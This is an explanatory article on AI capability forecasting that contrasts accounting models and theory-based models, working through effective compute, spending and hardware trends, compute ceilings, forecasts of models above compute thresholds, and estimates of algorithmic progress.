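# Accounting models and theory-based models in AI forecasting

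## What separates the two kinds of model

Accounting models and theory-based models are both used to forecast how much more capable frontier AI (the most advanced artificial intelligence systems of the day) will be in five years. An accounting model splits progress into components that researchers can measure or estimate, such as the money developers spend on chips and the computation a dollar buys. It projects each component along its own trend and then multiplies the results. A theory-based model is a set of causal equations for what makes each component grow, so a change in one component changes the growth of the others.

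Accounting models and theory-based models differ in whether their components influence one another. Forecasters use these labels loosely, and the usual ways of sorting forecasts don't follow this distinction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research institute RAND, groups as "compute-centric models" both a forecast that projects computing power on fixed trends and a forecast in which AI speeds up AI research. An earlier review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, separates "inside-view" models, which draw on detailed data about computation and algorithms, from "outside-view" models, which rely on broad historical base rates.

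### The quantities and how they combine

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Two developers can use the same training compute and get models of different quality because one has better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures this difference as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, efficiency has tripled. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Such efficiency gains are usually called "algorithmic progress", though Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* treats the term as a bit of a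 misnomer because better training data also contribute.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, using methods three times as efficient as those of the base year, has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A tenfold gain in efficiency therefore counts the same as ten times the computation. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on effective compute but describes it as a simplification that leaves out many important features of algorithmic progress.

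People often speak of "summing" the components, but the components themselves multiply. Dollars spent, times FLOP per dollar, gives training compute; training compute times algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. What adds up is the growth rates, once they are on a logarithmic scale. The customary unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten, and growth in OOM a year is the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, estimate that computation per dollar grows 1.5 times a year, investment in hardware 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency 3 times. In the two notations:

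- Levels multiply: 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 times a year.
- Growth rates add: 0.176 + 0.398 + 0.477 = 1.051 OOM a year.

Genewein and colleagues round this down to a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude, a year. Small differences in the yearly rate compound, so over five years the rounding lowers the projected growth in effective compute from a factor of about 180,000 to 100,000. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, and using 6 instead of 3 multiplies the five-year total by 32.

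Accounting models and theory-based models both still need a way to translate growth in compute into a forecast of capability. Genewein and colleagues consider this translation harder than forecasting the growth of compute. Exponential growth in compute produces exponential progress if capability rises in proportion to effective compute, but only linear progress if each further step in capability requires exponentially more effective compute. Two forecasters who agree about every component can therefore still disagree about what AI will be able to do.

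Forecasts commonly use two measures of AI capability. The time horizon, from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is the working time a skilled human would need, not the time the model takes. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI performance, into a single score. Cunningham and colleagues use the ECI in their calibration but warn that both metrics have flaws.

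### The parallel in economics

Economists have long used a similar pair of methods. One, growth accounting, divides a country's past growth among inputs such as capital and labour. It starts from a production function, an equation that gives output for any combination of those inputs. It also needs the elasticity of output to each input, which is the percentage change in output when that input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed.

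Suppose output grows 3% a year while capital grows 4% and labour 1%, and the elasticities are 0.3 for capital and 0.7 for labour. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of growth and labour for 0.7. The 1.1 points left over are the residual. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the residual "a measure of our ignorance". Robert Solow, who applied the method to the United States in 1957, attributed it to "technical change", by which he meant "any kind of shift in the production function". According to *Why Was Rate and Direction So Important?*, a chapter on the history of innovation economics, Solow recognised that technical change might have economic causes but took its growth rate as given.

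Researchers usually estimate algorithmic efficiency for AI forecasts in the same way. They observe performance and training compute, then attribute any improvement that compute does not explain to better algorithms. An error in the compute figures therefore makes algorithmic progress look larger or smaller than it was.

*Notes on Growth Accounting* (Barro, 1998) treats growth accounting as a preliminary step, to be followed by relating the inputs and the residual to their underlying causes. Growth theory takes up that second step. Paul Romer in 1990, and Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman in 1991, built models in which a country's technology is a product of economic activity. According to *The Neoclassical Revival in Growth Economics*, they were motivated by a belief that differences in physical and human capital were too small to explain the enormous gaps in income between countries. Better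 accounting then weakened the case for that belief. In 1992, Gregory Mankiw, David Romer and David Weil added human capital to Solow's model and found that it could explain 78% of the variation in output per person across countries in 1985. Economists later disputed that result too, but the episode is still a warning for AI forecasting, because a large residual can be a sign of badly measured inputs as easily as of the need for a new theory.

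A theory-based model of AI looks much like growth theory with the names changed. Cunningham and colleagues begin with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in which A stands for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour:

new improvements per year = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ is an elasticity, so one per cent more labour yields λ per cent more improvements. The exponent β measures how past success affects new improvements. When β is positive, ideas get harder to find, because doubling A less than doubles the yearly improvements. If the research staff stays the same size, A then grows by a smaller percentage each year. An accounting model would replace the equation with a statement such as "A triples every year".

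*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) applies both approaches to AI progress. It compares a production function, which combines computing resources and developers' time to produce new models, with "black-box" scaling laws, which relate compute directly to performance without modeling the mechanism. It finds that growth in computing power is the dominant driver of progress, but that the production function captures its role better than the scaling laws do.

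### Holding one component down

Holding one component down shows which kind a model is. The other components keep their trends in an accounting model but change in response in a theory-based one.

Genewein and colleagues give a clear example of the accounting answer. They argue that even if investment could not keep growing 2.5 times a year, better hardware and algorithms would still cut the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. This assumes that hardware and algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if investment stalled.

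*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes the opposite. Its equation for algorithmic progress resembles the one above, except that the input is experimental compute, the computation that developers use to try out ideas. Slower growth in compute therefore slows the growth of algorithmic efficiency. The model leaves out research labour because it assumes that compute is the bottleneck, and it would no longer apply if AI systems became able to drive algorithmic progress without more compute.

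The two kinds of model give very different forecasts if spending stops growing. With the three growth factors from before, an accounting model has effective compute still growing 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, or about 1,800-fold over five years. The result changes if algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to compute, measured in OOM. Growth in compute falls from 3.75 times a year to 1.5 times, which is 31% of its former pace in OOM. Growth in algorithmic efficiency falls in the same proportion, from 3 times a year to 1.4 times. Effective compute then grows about 2.1 times a year, or roughly 40-fold over five years. In Jones's equation the slowdown would come with a lag, so 40-fold is a low-end figure, but the two forecasts would still be far apart.

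If spending had kept growing, the two models would have given exactly the same forecast, so a good fit to a decade of smooth trends does little to show which kind is right. Existing estimates describe algorithmic progress as a function of time, but compute budgets grew exponentially over the same years, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that larger budgets may have caused much of the apparent progress. If so, the components of an accounting model were never independent, and their separate trend lines held only because compute kept growing.

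Independence also matters in economists' version of the method, growth accounting. According to *Notes on Growth Accounting*, the method is especially useful when the causes of input growth are largely separate from the causes of technological change. Independence can fail even in a model that doesn't multiply its factors together. For example, one forecast of whole brain emulation, the simulation of a human brain in software, assumes the technology will arrive when the last of its ingredients does, whether that is hardware, funding, brain scanning or neuroscience. The forecast treats these arrival dates as independent, but Epoch AI objected in a review that rapid progress in scanning would probably speed up neuroscience.

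Responses can also accelerate progress. For example, better AI may help researchers find better algorithms, which further improve AI. A model with fixed trends captures the effects of this feedback loop only to the extent that past data already contain them.

### The trend line as a baseline

A third method plots past capability scores against the date and extends the line, without using components. In a review, Sarma and colleagues report that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Five more years at that pace would multiply it by about 380. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was nearly five hours in December 2025, and 380 times that is roughly 1,900 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Sarma and colleagues also mention signs of acceleration, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If it were four months, the factor would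 be about 33,000.

The line starts from observed performance, so it doesn't require an estimate of how effective compute translates into capability, and it has few parts that can go wrong. But it doesn't explain why the trend occurs. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presents a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, lists factors that a plain extension of METR's line leaves out. Growth in compute and labour may slow, which would bend the line down, while automation of AI research may bend it up. Successive doublings may also become easier or harder as tasks get longer.

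Accounting models and theory-based models both have to predict better than a simple trend line. The fair comparison is a backtest, in which forecasters fit each method to data up to some past date and score its predictions against later data. If a model with many components can't beat the trend line, the extra components have added sources of error without improving the forecast. If the more elaborate models do have an advantage, it should appear when an input departs from its trend.

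Brundage (2015), in *Modeling Progress in AI*, made an early case for going beyond trend extrapolation. He observed that people argued about intelligence explosions and mass unemployment using theories of AI progress too vague to check or extrapolate. In the forecasting literature he reviewed, the baseline, a simple exponential, often describes a technology's progress surprisingly well. That literature also suggests that quantitative forecasts do better than qualitative ones and short-term forecasts better than long-term ones. Brundage wanted hardware to be an explicit independent variable, alongside some measure of human research effort. An accounting model could include both. But he also pointed out a causal link between two components, hardware and algorithms: faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, which speeds up the search for algorithms.

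### Where the main models sit

Few working models are purely accounting or purely theory-based. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* is close to pure accounting. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, Bio Anchors, projects similar components and compares them with an estimate, based on biological brains, of the compute AI would need. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps that kind of compute requirement and adds the automation of AI research. The table orders the models from accounting to theory, with the trend line at the top for comparison.

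| Position | Model | Reason for the placing |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, off the scale | METR's time-horizon trend | extends past scores by date, without components |
| Pure accounting | Genewein and colleagues' tenfold-a-year estimate | multiplies three separate growth factors |
| Near-pure accounting | Epoch AI's Direct Approach model | extrapolates algorithms, investment and hardware, then compares them with a compute requirement |
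| Near-pure accounting | Bio Anchors | does the same with a requirement drawn from biology |
| Hybrid | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | takes compute growth as given and lets algorithmic progress respond |
| Hybrid | AI Futures Model | starts from METR's trend and lets research automation bend it |
| Hybrid, mostly theory | Full Takeoff Model | joins a fixed compute requirement to a feedback loop through AI research |
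| Hybrid, mostly theory | *GATE* | joins a similar requirement and loop to a model of the whole economy |
| Full theory | Cunningham and colleagues' model with economic feedback | lets capability, algorithms, compute, data and output affect one another |

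## Building an accounting forecast from spending, hardware and compute

An accounting forecast of AI capability takes six steps. The forecaster writes down the identity, measures each component, chooses a trend and a ceiling for each, and decides how uncertain the components are and whether their errors are correlated. They then multiply the components and use the resulting compute to predict what AI will be able to do. The first five steps are mostly arithmetic on estimated quantities, but the last depends on a theory of capability, and reasonable changes to that theory can move a forecast by decades.

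### The identity and a worked example

The simplest identity for training compute has two components:

training compute (FLOP) = training cost (dollars) × FLOP per dollar

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026, reports that training cost grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and chip performance per dollar by a factor of 1.49. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows by a factor of 3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2 a year. Epoch AI's own figure for training compute is 5. The difference of about 4% a year compounds to 23% over five years.

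The match is looser than it looks, because the training compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend starts in 2023. Epoch AI fitted the chip trend to only 12 quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66% growth a year. Growth was also uneven, at about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly a doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The cost trend is just as sensitive to dates. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016. If cost growth is 2.4 times a year instead of 3.5, the identity gives compute growth of only 3.6 times a year.

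Both components also have to use the same kind of dollars, constant or current. The 1.49 is in constant 2025 dollars, and in current dollars it is 1.45. Epoch AI's earlier cost data were in constant 2023 dollars, according to Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024). If the 3.5 also excludes inflation, the correct multiplier is 1.49. If it includes inflation, the correct multiplier is 1.45, and the product falls to 5.1.

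Another mismatch is that the chip trend averages over every AI chip sold and uses the peak speeds on specification sheets. Frontier developers may buy better chips than the average customer, and their training runs achieve only a share of peak speed, called utilisation. Epoch AI found that utilisation grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year, though in a sample of only 22 models. Including that trend would raise the product from 5.2 to 5.7. The agreement between 5.2 and 5 is therefore partly luck, but it is still good evidence against a large error in any one component.

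Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) derives its spending trend, growth of about 3x a year, from the trends in training compute, hardware and run length. Multiplying spending, hardware and run length back together can only return the same compute trend, so the match is not evidence that the components are right.

### Counting the length of training runs once

According to Epoch AI, the length of training runs has also grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020. The cost figure already includes this growth, because Epoch AI spreads the cost of the computing cluster over time and charges each run for its share. Adding run length as a third factor, to get 3.5 × 1.49 × 1.4 = 7.3 times a year, would count it twice.

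Suppose a cluster costs $1 billion and lasts 1,000 days. A 100-day run costs $100 million and a 200-day run costs $200 million. The longer run uses twice the compute and costs twice as much, so FLOP per dollar is the same. Spending already includes run length, so counting it again would overstate growth by a factor of 1.4 every year, or 5.4 over five years.

Run length does belong in the identity when spending means the purchase price of the whole cluster, which is the same however long the run lasts:

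training compute = cluster price × peak FLOP per second per dollar × utilisation × run length in seconds

Epoch AI's forecast of model counts uses this version. Either version works, but a forecaster who takes spending from one and run length from the other will count the same growth twice.

### Choosing a trend and an interval

A growth rate measured over a long window averages out unusual years but is slower to reflect a change in trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010 and 5 times a year since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI analysis recommended a baseline of 4 to 5 times a year, before adjusting for bottlenecks or speed-ups. Over five years, that range compounds to total growth of about 1,000 to 3,100 times. Very short windows are riskier. For example, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has since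 grown about 2.5 times a year.

Each trend then needs an interval, and the intervals must be combined. Suppose the spending trend of 3.5 has the same proportional uncertainty as the one Cottier and colleagues found, about 20% either way. On a logarithmic scale, that is ±0.081 OOM a year. The interval for chips is ±0.043 OOM. If the errors are independent, an overestimate of one component will sometimes offset an underestimate of the other, and the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, ±0.092 OOM. If the errors always move together, they add up to ±0.124 OOM.

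| Relation between the two errors | Growth in compute per year | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.2 to 6.4 times | 1,300 to 11,000 times |
| Always in the same direction | 3.9 to 6.9 times | 930 to 16,000 times |
| Always in opposite directions | 4.8 to 5.7 times | 2,500 to 5,900 times |

The spending and hardware components could plausibly be correlated either positively or negatively. Epoch AI notes that high investment might draw more effort into improving hardware, which would make both components high at once, but its model-count forecast doesn't include this interaction. However, an analyst who overestimates the rise in chip prices will overstate spending and understate performance per dollar, and those errors cancel when the two are multiplied.

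Errors can also be correlated from one year to the next. The five-year ranges in the table are based on a constant but unknown growth rate, so an error in the first year recurs in the other four. If growth varied at random around a known average, years of fast and slow growth would partly cancel, and the range for independent errors would narrow to about 2,400 to 6,200 times. The wider range is safer because a forecaster who picks the wrong trend is usually wrong in the same direction every year.

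### Ceilings on power, chips and capital

No component can grow several-fold a year indefinitely. The usual remedy is a cap, which leaves the trend alone at first and then bends it. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses this formula, in which v is the value on the trend and l is the limit:

capped value = l × (1 − e^(−v/l))

The cap removes about 5% of the trend value when the trend is at a tenth of the limit, and 37% when the trend reaches the limit. As the trend rises further, the capped value approaches l without passing it.

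Setting the limit is harder than applying it. Epoch AI capped spending on a single training run at a share of gross world product, with an 80% interval from 0.0137% to 1.46%, or $16 billion to $1.7 trillion in 2023. Spending that grows by a factor of 3.5 each year would cross that range in less than four years, so a forecaster can infer from the cap that growth must slow, but not precisely when.

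The world's supply of chips sets a tighter limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Their compute can grow faster than the world total only if their share rises. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share reaches about 80% within five years. After that, continued fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically accelerates economic growth. The limit on capital therefore depends on AI's effect on the economy, which an accounting model does not include.

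Construction sets a firmer limit on compute over the next two or three years, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The largest known site today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so a 100-day run on all of Hyperion at 40% utilisation would use about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

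That would be below the trend. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach roughly 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP by April 2028, when a 100-day run started in January would finish. A nine-month run would reach 3.5 × 10²⁸, but the trend would be at 9 × 10²⁸ by the time it ended. To stay on trend, developers would have to compute at lower precision, combine several sites or build a larger one.

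Epoch AI argues that training runs longer than nine months are a poor use of money, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and nothing else changed, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Developers could respond by using more chips, but an accounting model won't include that response unless the forecaster adds it.

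### Forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold

Two forecasts from 2025 use the method to estimate how many AI models will exceed a fixed compute threshold. That number affects how much work it will take to enforce the EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that may pose systemic risks.

Epoch AI's forecast starts from the largest training run. The price of the cluster, hardware price-performance and run length determine the size of that run. The other three inputs are the number of notable models (for example, highly cited or state-of-the-art ones) published each year, the number within a factor of ten of the largest run, and the historical spread of compute across models. The simulation draws each year's models from the projected spread and counts those above the compute threshold. Epoch AI varied three of the six inputs to make its scenarios.

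| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models published in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models within a factor of ten of the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The researchers first priced the largest cluster in 2030 at about $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. To check the forecast, they added up the electricity that all the projected training runs would need and found the results unreasonably high, so they cut the median price by a third and the aggressive price by half. Even after the cuts, training in the aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, whereas projections of power demand for all AI centre on about 100.

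Epoch AI describes the median scenario as sustaining growth in training compute of 4.6 times a year, but the factors in the identity multiply to only about 3.4. Cluster price rises from about $3 billion at the start of 2025 to $200 billion in 2030, or about 2.3 times a year, and the median trends are 1.3 for price-performance and 1.13 for run length. The power check explains only part of the gap.

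The total number of models and the spread of compute among them affect the count more than investment does, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is ordinary by 2030. In Epoch AI's backtest, two-year forecasts missed the yearly count by 5 models on average and five-year forecasts by 8.5. These tests extrapolated training compute directly, so they support the counting method but provide little evidence about the forecast of spending and hardware.

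Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started with the total compute used for AI, which they projected to grow about 4.1 times a year. That rate is a subjective blend of two estimates, 3.4 from chip supply and 6.3 from past training runs, with three times as much weight on the lower one. They assigned 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They assumed the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. A smaller share leaves enough compute to train more models of nearly the same size, so this assumption strongly affects the forecast number of models.

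Kumar and Manning expect 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP (45 to 148). For the higher threshold, their forecast starts close to Epoch AI's but grows more slowly. They expect 7 models by the end of 2025 and 47 by the end of 2027, while Epoch AI expects 10 and 80. If the threshold is instead set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, the number of new models above it stays steady at 14 to 16 a year.

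Kumar and Manning checked their model against the years 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% interval. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check shows that it can reproduce past counts and is weak evidence that it can predict future ones.

Later counts don't show whether the forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI has identified 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. That is consistent with Kumar and Manning's interval of 32 to 64 for the end of 2025, but the newest models on Epoch AI's list date from around the middle of that year. For 10²⁶ FLOP, the list has estimates above the threshold for only two models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Adding Grok 4 makes three, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's interval of 3 to 11. The forecasts may have been too high, or developers may have trained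 large models without publishing the details. Epoch AI has little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025. Where it has to infer compute from benchmark scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

### From compute to capability

A forecaster can count models without a view about what they can do, but forecasting capability also requires an estimate of algorithmic efficiency and a rule for how much effective compute a given capability takes. Bio Anchors bases this rule on biology, while Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases it on scaling laws, fitted equations that relate a model's size and training data to its performance.

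The target in the Direct Approach is transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI assumes that a model could do this if it wrote scientific papers that a human judge couldn't tell from a scientist's. The calculation begins with the Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

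L is the model's average error in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because text is never fully predictable. The gap between L and E measures how much evidence each token gives, on average, that a machine wrote the text. If the gap halves, an ideal judge needs about twice as much text to identify the machine.

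Epoch AI's median guess, from an internal poll, is that human judges need 53 times as much text as an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a person's. The other main input is how much text the model must produce without a human detecting it, with an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. The middle of that range on a log scale is about 21,000 tokens, which corresponds to about 400 tokens for an ideal judge. The scaling law then gives the compute at which the gap between model and human text is small enough for an ideal judge to need that many.

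Small changes in these guesses have large effects because the gap closes slowly. If developers divide compute optimally between parameters and data, the gap is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power αβ/(α + β). With the published values of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, that exponent is about 0.15. Making the undetectable text ten times longer therefore takes roughly 3 million times as much compute (about 6.5 OOM).

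Epoch AI also lowered the requirement because AI might transform science without imitating scientists perfectly, and took into account that runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP had not produced transformative AI. Each simulation then multiplies capped spending, FLOP per dollar and capped algorithmic efficiency, and records the first year the product exceeds the requirement. With the default settings, 57% of simulations meet the requirement by 2030 and 85% by 2050. Epoch AI presents these figures as the output of extrapolation, not as its overall view.

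*Now THIS is forecasting*, from the AI safety think tank Convergence Analysis, changed the forecasting model's inputs one at a time. The median date for transformative AI was initially 2033. It moved to 2057 when the AI had to stay undetected for ten times as much text, and to 2076 when human judges were only two to five times slower than ideal. Epoch AI had found problems with DeepMind's published scaling law and refitted it. In a separate version of the forecasting model, the new fit lowered the median compute requirement from about 10³⁶ to 10³⁴ FLOP and brought the median date forward from 2054 to 2044.

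These changes all concern the theoretical claim that a model whose writing passes for a scientist's can do a scientist's work, and that a scaling law fitted to internet text still holds after compute has grown by many orders of magnitude. They leave the forecast of spending and hardware unchanged. The accounting identity is true by definition, but the theoretical claim could be false even if every component of the identity stayed exactly on trend. Someone who rejects the claim can still use the compute forecast with a different rule for capability.

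## Estimating algorithmic progress, the component nobody observes directly

Forecasters can check spending and hardware against price lists and chip sales, but they have to infer algorithmic efficiency as a residual, the progress that compute doesn't explain. Published estimates of its growth range from about 2x to 60x a year. Some of that spread is error, and some arises because studies use the same name for different quantities.

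### Calculating the residual

The simplest version of the calculation comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the ECI. For capability scores based on 38 benchmarks, they assumed that

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is the gain in score from more compute when methods stay the same, and b is the quality of the methods. Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. The estimate comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 points.

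The frontier score has risen by about 0.55 points a year. Suppose that frontier training compute grew fivefold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure. Then:

- Compute explains 0.168 × ln 5 = 0.27 points of the yearly gain.
- The residual is 0.55 − 0.27 = 0.28 points.
- Gaining those 0.28 points with the old methods would have taken e^(0.28/0.168) = 5.3 times as much compute.

Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew by a factor of 5.3 in a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues used each frontier model's own compute instead of a trend, and got a residual of 0.297 points and a growth factor of about 6.

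The estimate depends heavily on the slope, k. The example's result of 5.3 times a year rises to 20 with the slope from the LLaMA 3.1 models alone (0.12) and falls to 3 with the slope from the LLaMA 2 models (0.20). A lower slope raises the estimate in two ways, because compute then explains less of the gain and matching each remaining point takes more compute. This sensitivity to k is the main reason the paper's range is so wide, from 1 to 50 times a year. The researchers are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 slope but found no strong reason to exclude it.

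### What the published estimates measure

An older estimate, about 3 times a year, comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They assembled data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, scored by how well each predicted standard samples of text. They then took the Chinchilla scaling law and let the effective number of parameters and the effective quantity of data grow exponentially with the release date:

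N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀))  and  D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the release year and Y₀ a reference year. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the growth rates α′ and β′ add up to the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. In the preferred fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold reduction per year (1.8 to 6.3).

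This figure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and only the period before the first reasoning models. Extended over the nine years to 2023, it implies a gain of about 22,000 times, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not directly observe a gain of even 10,000 times in their data.

Other estimates are meant to cover the whole stack, including post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason. Cunningham and colleagues list two, 3.5 times a year from Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) and 10 times a year from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Neither covers post-training well, because developers publish little about the compute it uses. Epoch AI classes the first as mostly about pretraining. Its own figure of 10 is the author's best guess after reading the literature, with an 80%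 interval of 2 to 50, rather than a new measurement. Post-training gains can be large, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics benchmarks as they would have from ten times the training compute.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, compares three figures for algorithmic progress that agree on 3 to 4 times a year: the eight-month halving time, a guess of about 4 by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of 3 from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement is weak support because Amodei's figure has no published derivation and the price estimate concerns the cost of running models, not training them.

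### Catch-up and frontier progress

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a score that some model has already reached. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better methods give to the largest training runs. An accounting forecast of the most capable models needs the frontier rate. The catch-up rate is useful for other forecasts, such as how soon a small developer could reproduce today's best model.

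Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, shows why the two rates differ. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. That is a more than thirtyfold gain in catch-up efficiency, but it doesn't advance the frontier because the teacher has to exist first. The usual count of training compute also leaves out the compute used by the teacher. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models from their data for this reason, which makes their estimate of 6 times a year one of the closer approximations to a frontier rate. When they tracked the models with the most efficient methods, whether or not those models led in capability, the estimate rose to 9 times a year.

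Catch-up estimates are higher still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits a separate trend to each of several capability levels. The median slope is 16× per year, well below the 60× in the title. The author expects 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A commenter on the post's LessWrong version accepted 16× to 26× as a plausible fall in the cost of reaching benchmark scores but thought it overstated algorithmic progress, partly because developers tune later models to the benchmarks and test questions leak into training data.

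Fitting a line at each capability level avoids assuming a slope k, but it leaves only a handful of models per line. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in one dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge and reasoning. The researchers regressed the log-odds of a correct answer on the base-10 logarithm of training compute, with separate terms for the release period and the developer. Ten times the compute raised the log-odds by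 0.789, and release in the last period instead of the first raised them by 0.692. Progress shared across developers therefore had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5.

The midpoints of those periods are about 19.5 months apart, so a factor of 7.5 is roughly 3.5 times a year. But the coefficient for the middle period, 0.702, is already as large as the one for the last, so shared efficiency did not measurably improve after the first half of 2024. Among the ten major developers alone, shared progress was a factor of only about 2.2 over the whole span and was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

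Below the frontier, the compute a major developer needed to score 15% (after correcting for guesses) fell 50-fold. With small developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance to compute. They estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of their last period, used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, the best of their first.

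That comparison probably overstates the role of compute. It uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times the largest run in Epoch AI's data. At fivefold growth a year, frontier compute would have risen only 56-fold over the sample's two and a half years. With the same coefficients, that increase would add 1.4 to the log-odds, still twice the 0.7 from shared progress. Mertens and colleagues also ran the analysis without the outside estimates and still found that compute dominated. They excluded ten reasoning models and report that including them makes frontier progress depend less on scale.

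| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | models at the capability frontier | 6× | 1 to 50 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | models with the most efficient methods | 9× | 3 to 40 |
| Mertens and colleagues | progress shared by all developers | 3.5× (converted to a yearly rate) | not given |
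| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | whole stack, mostly pretraining in practice | 3.5× | 2 to 40 |
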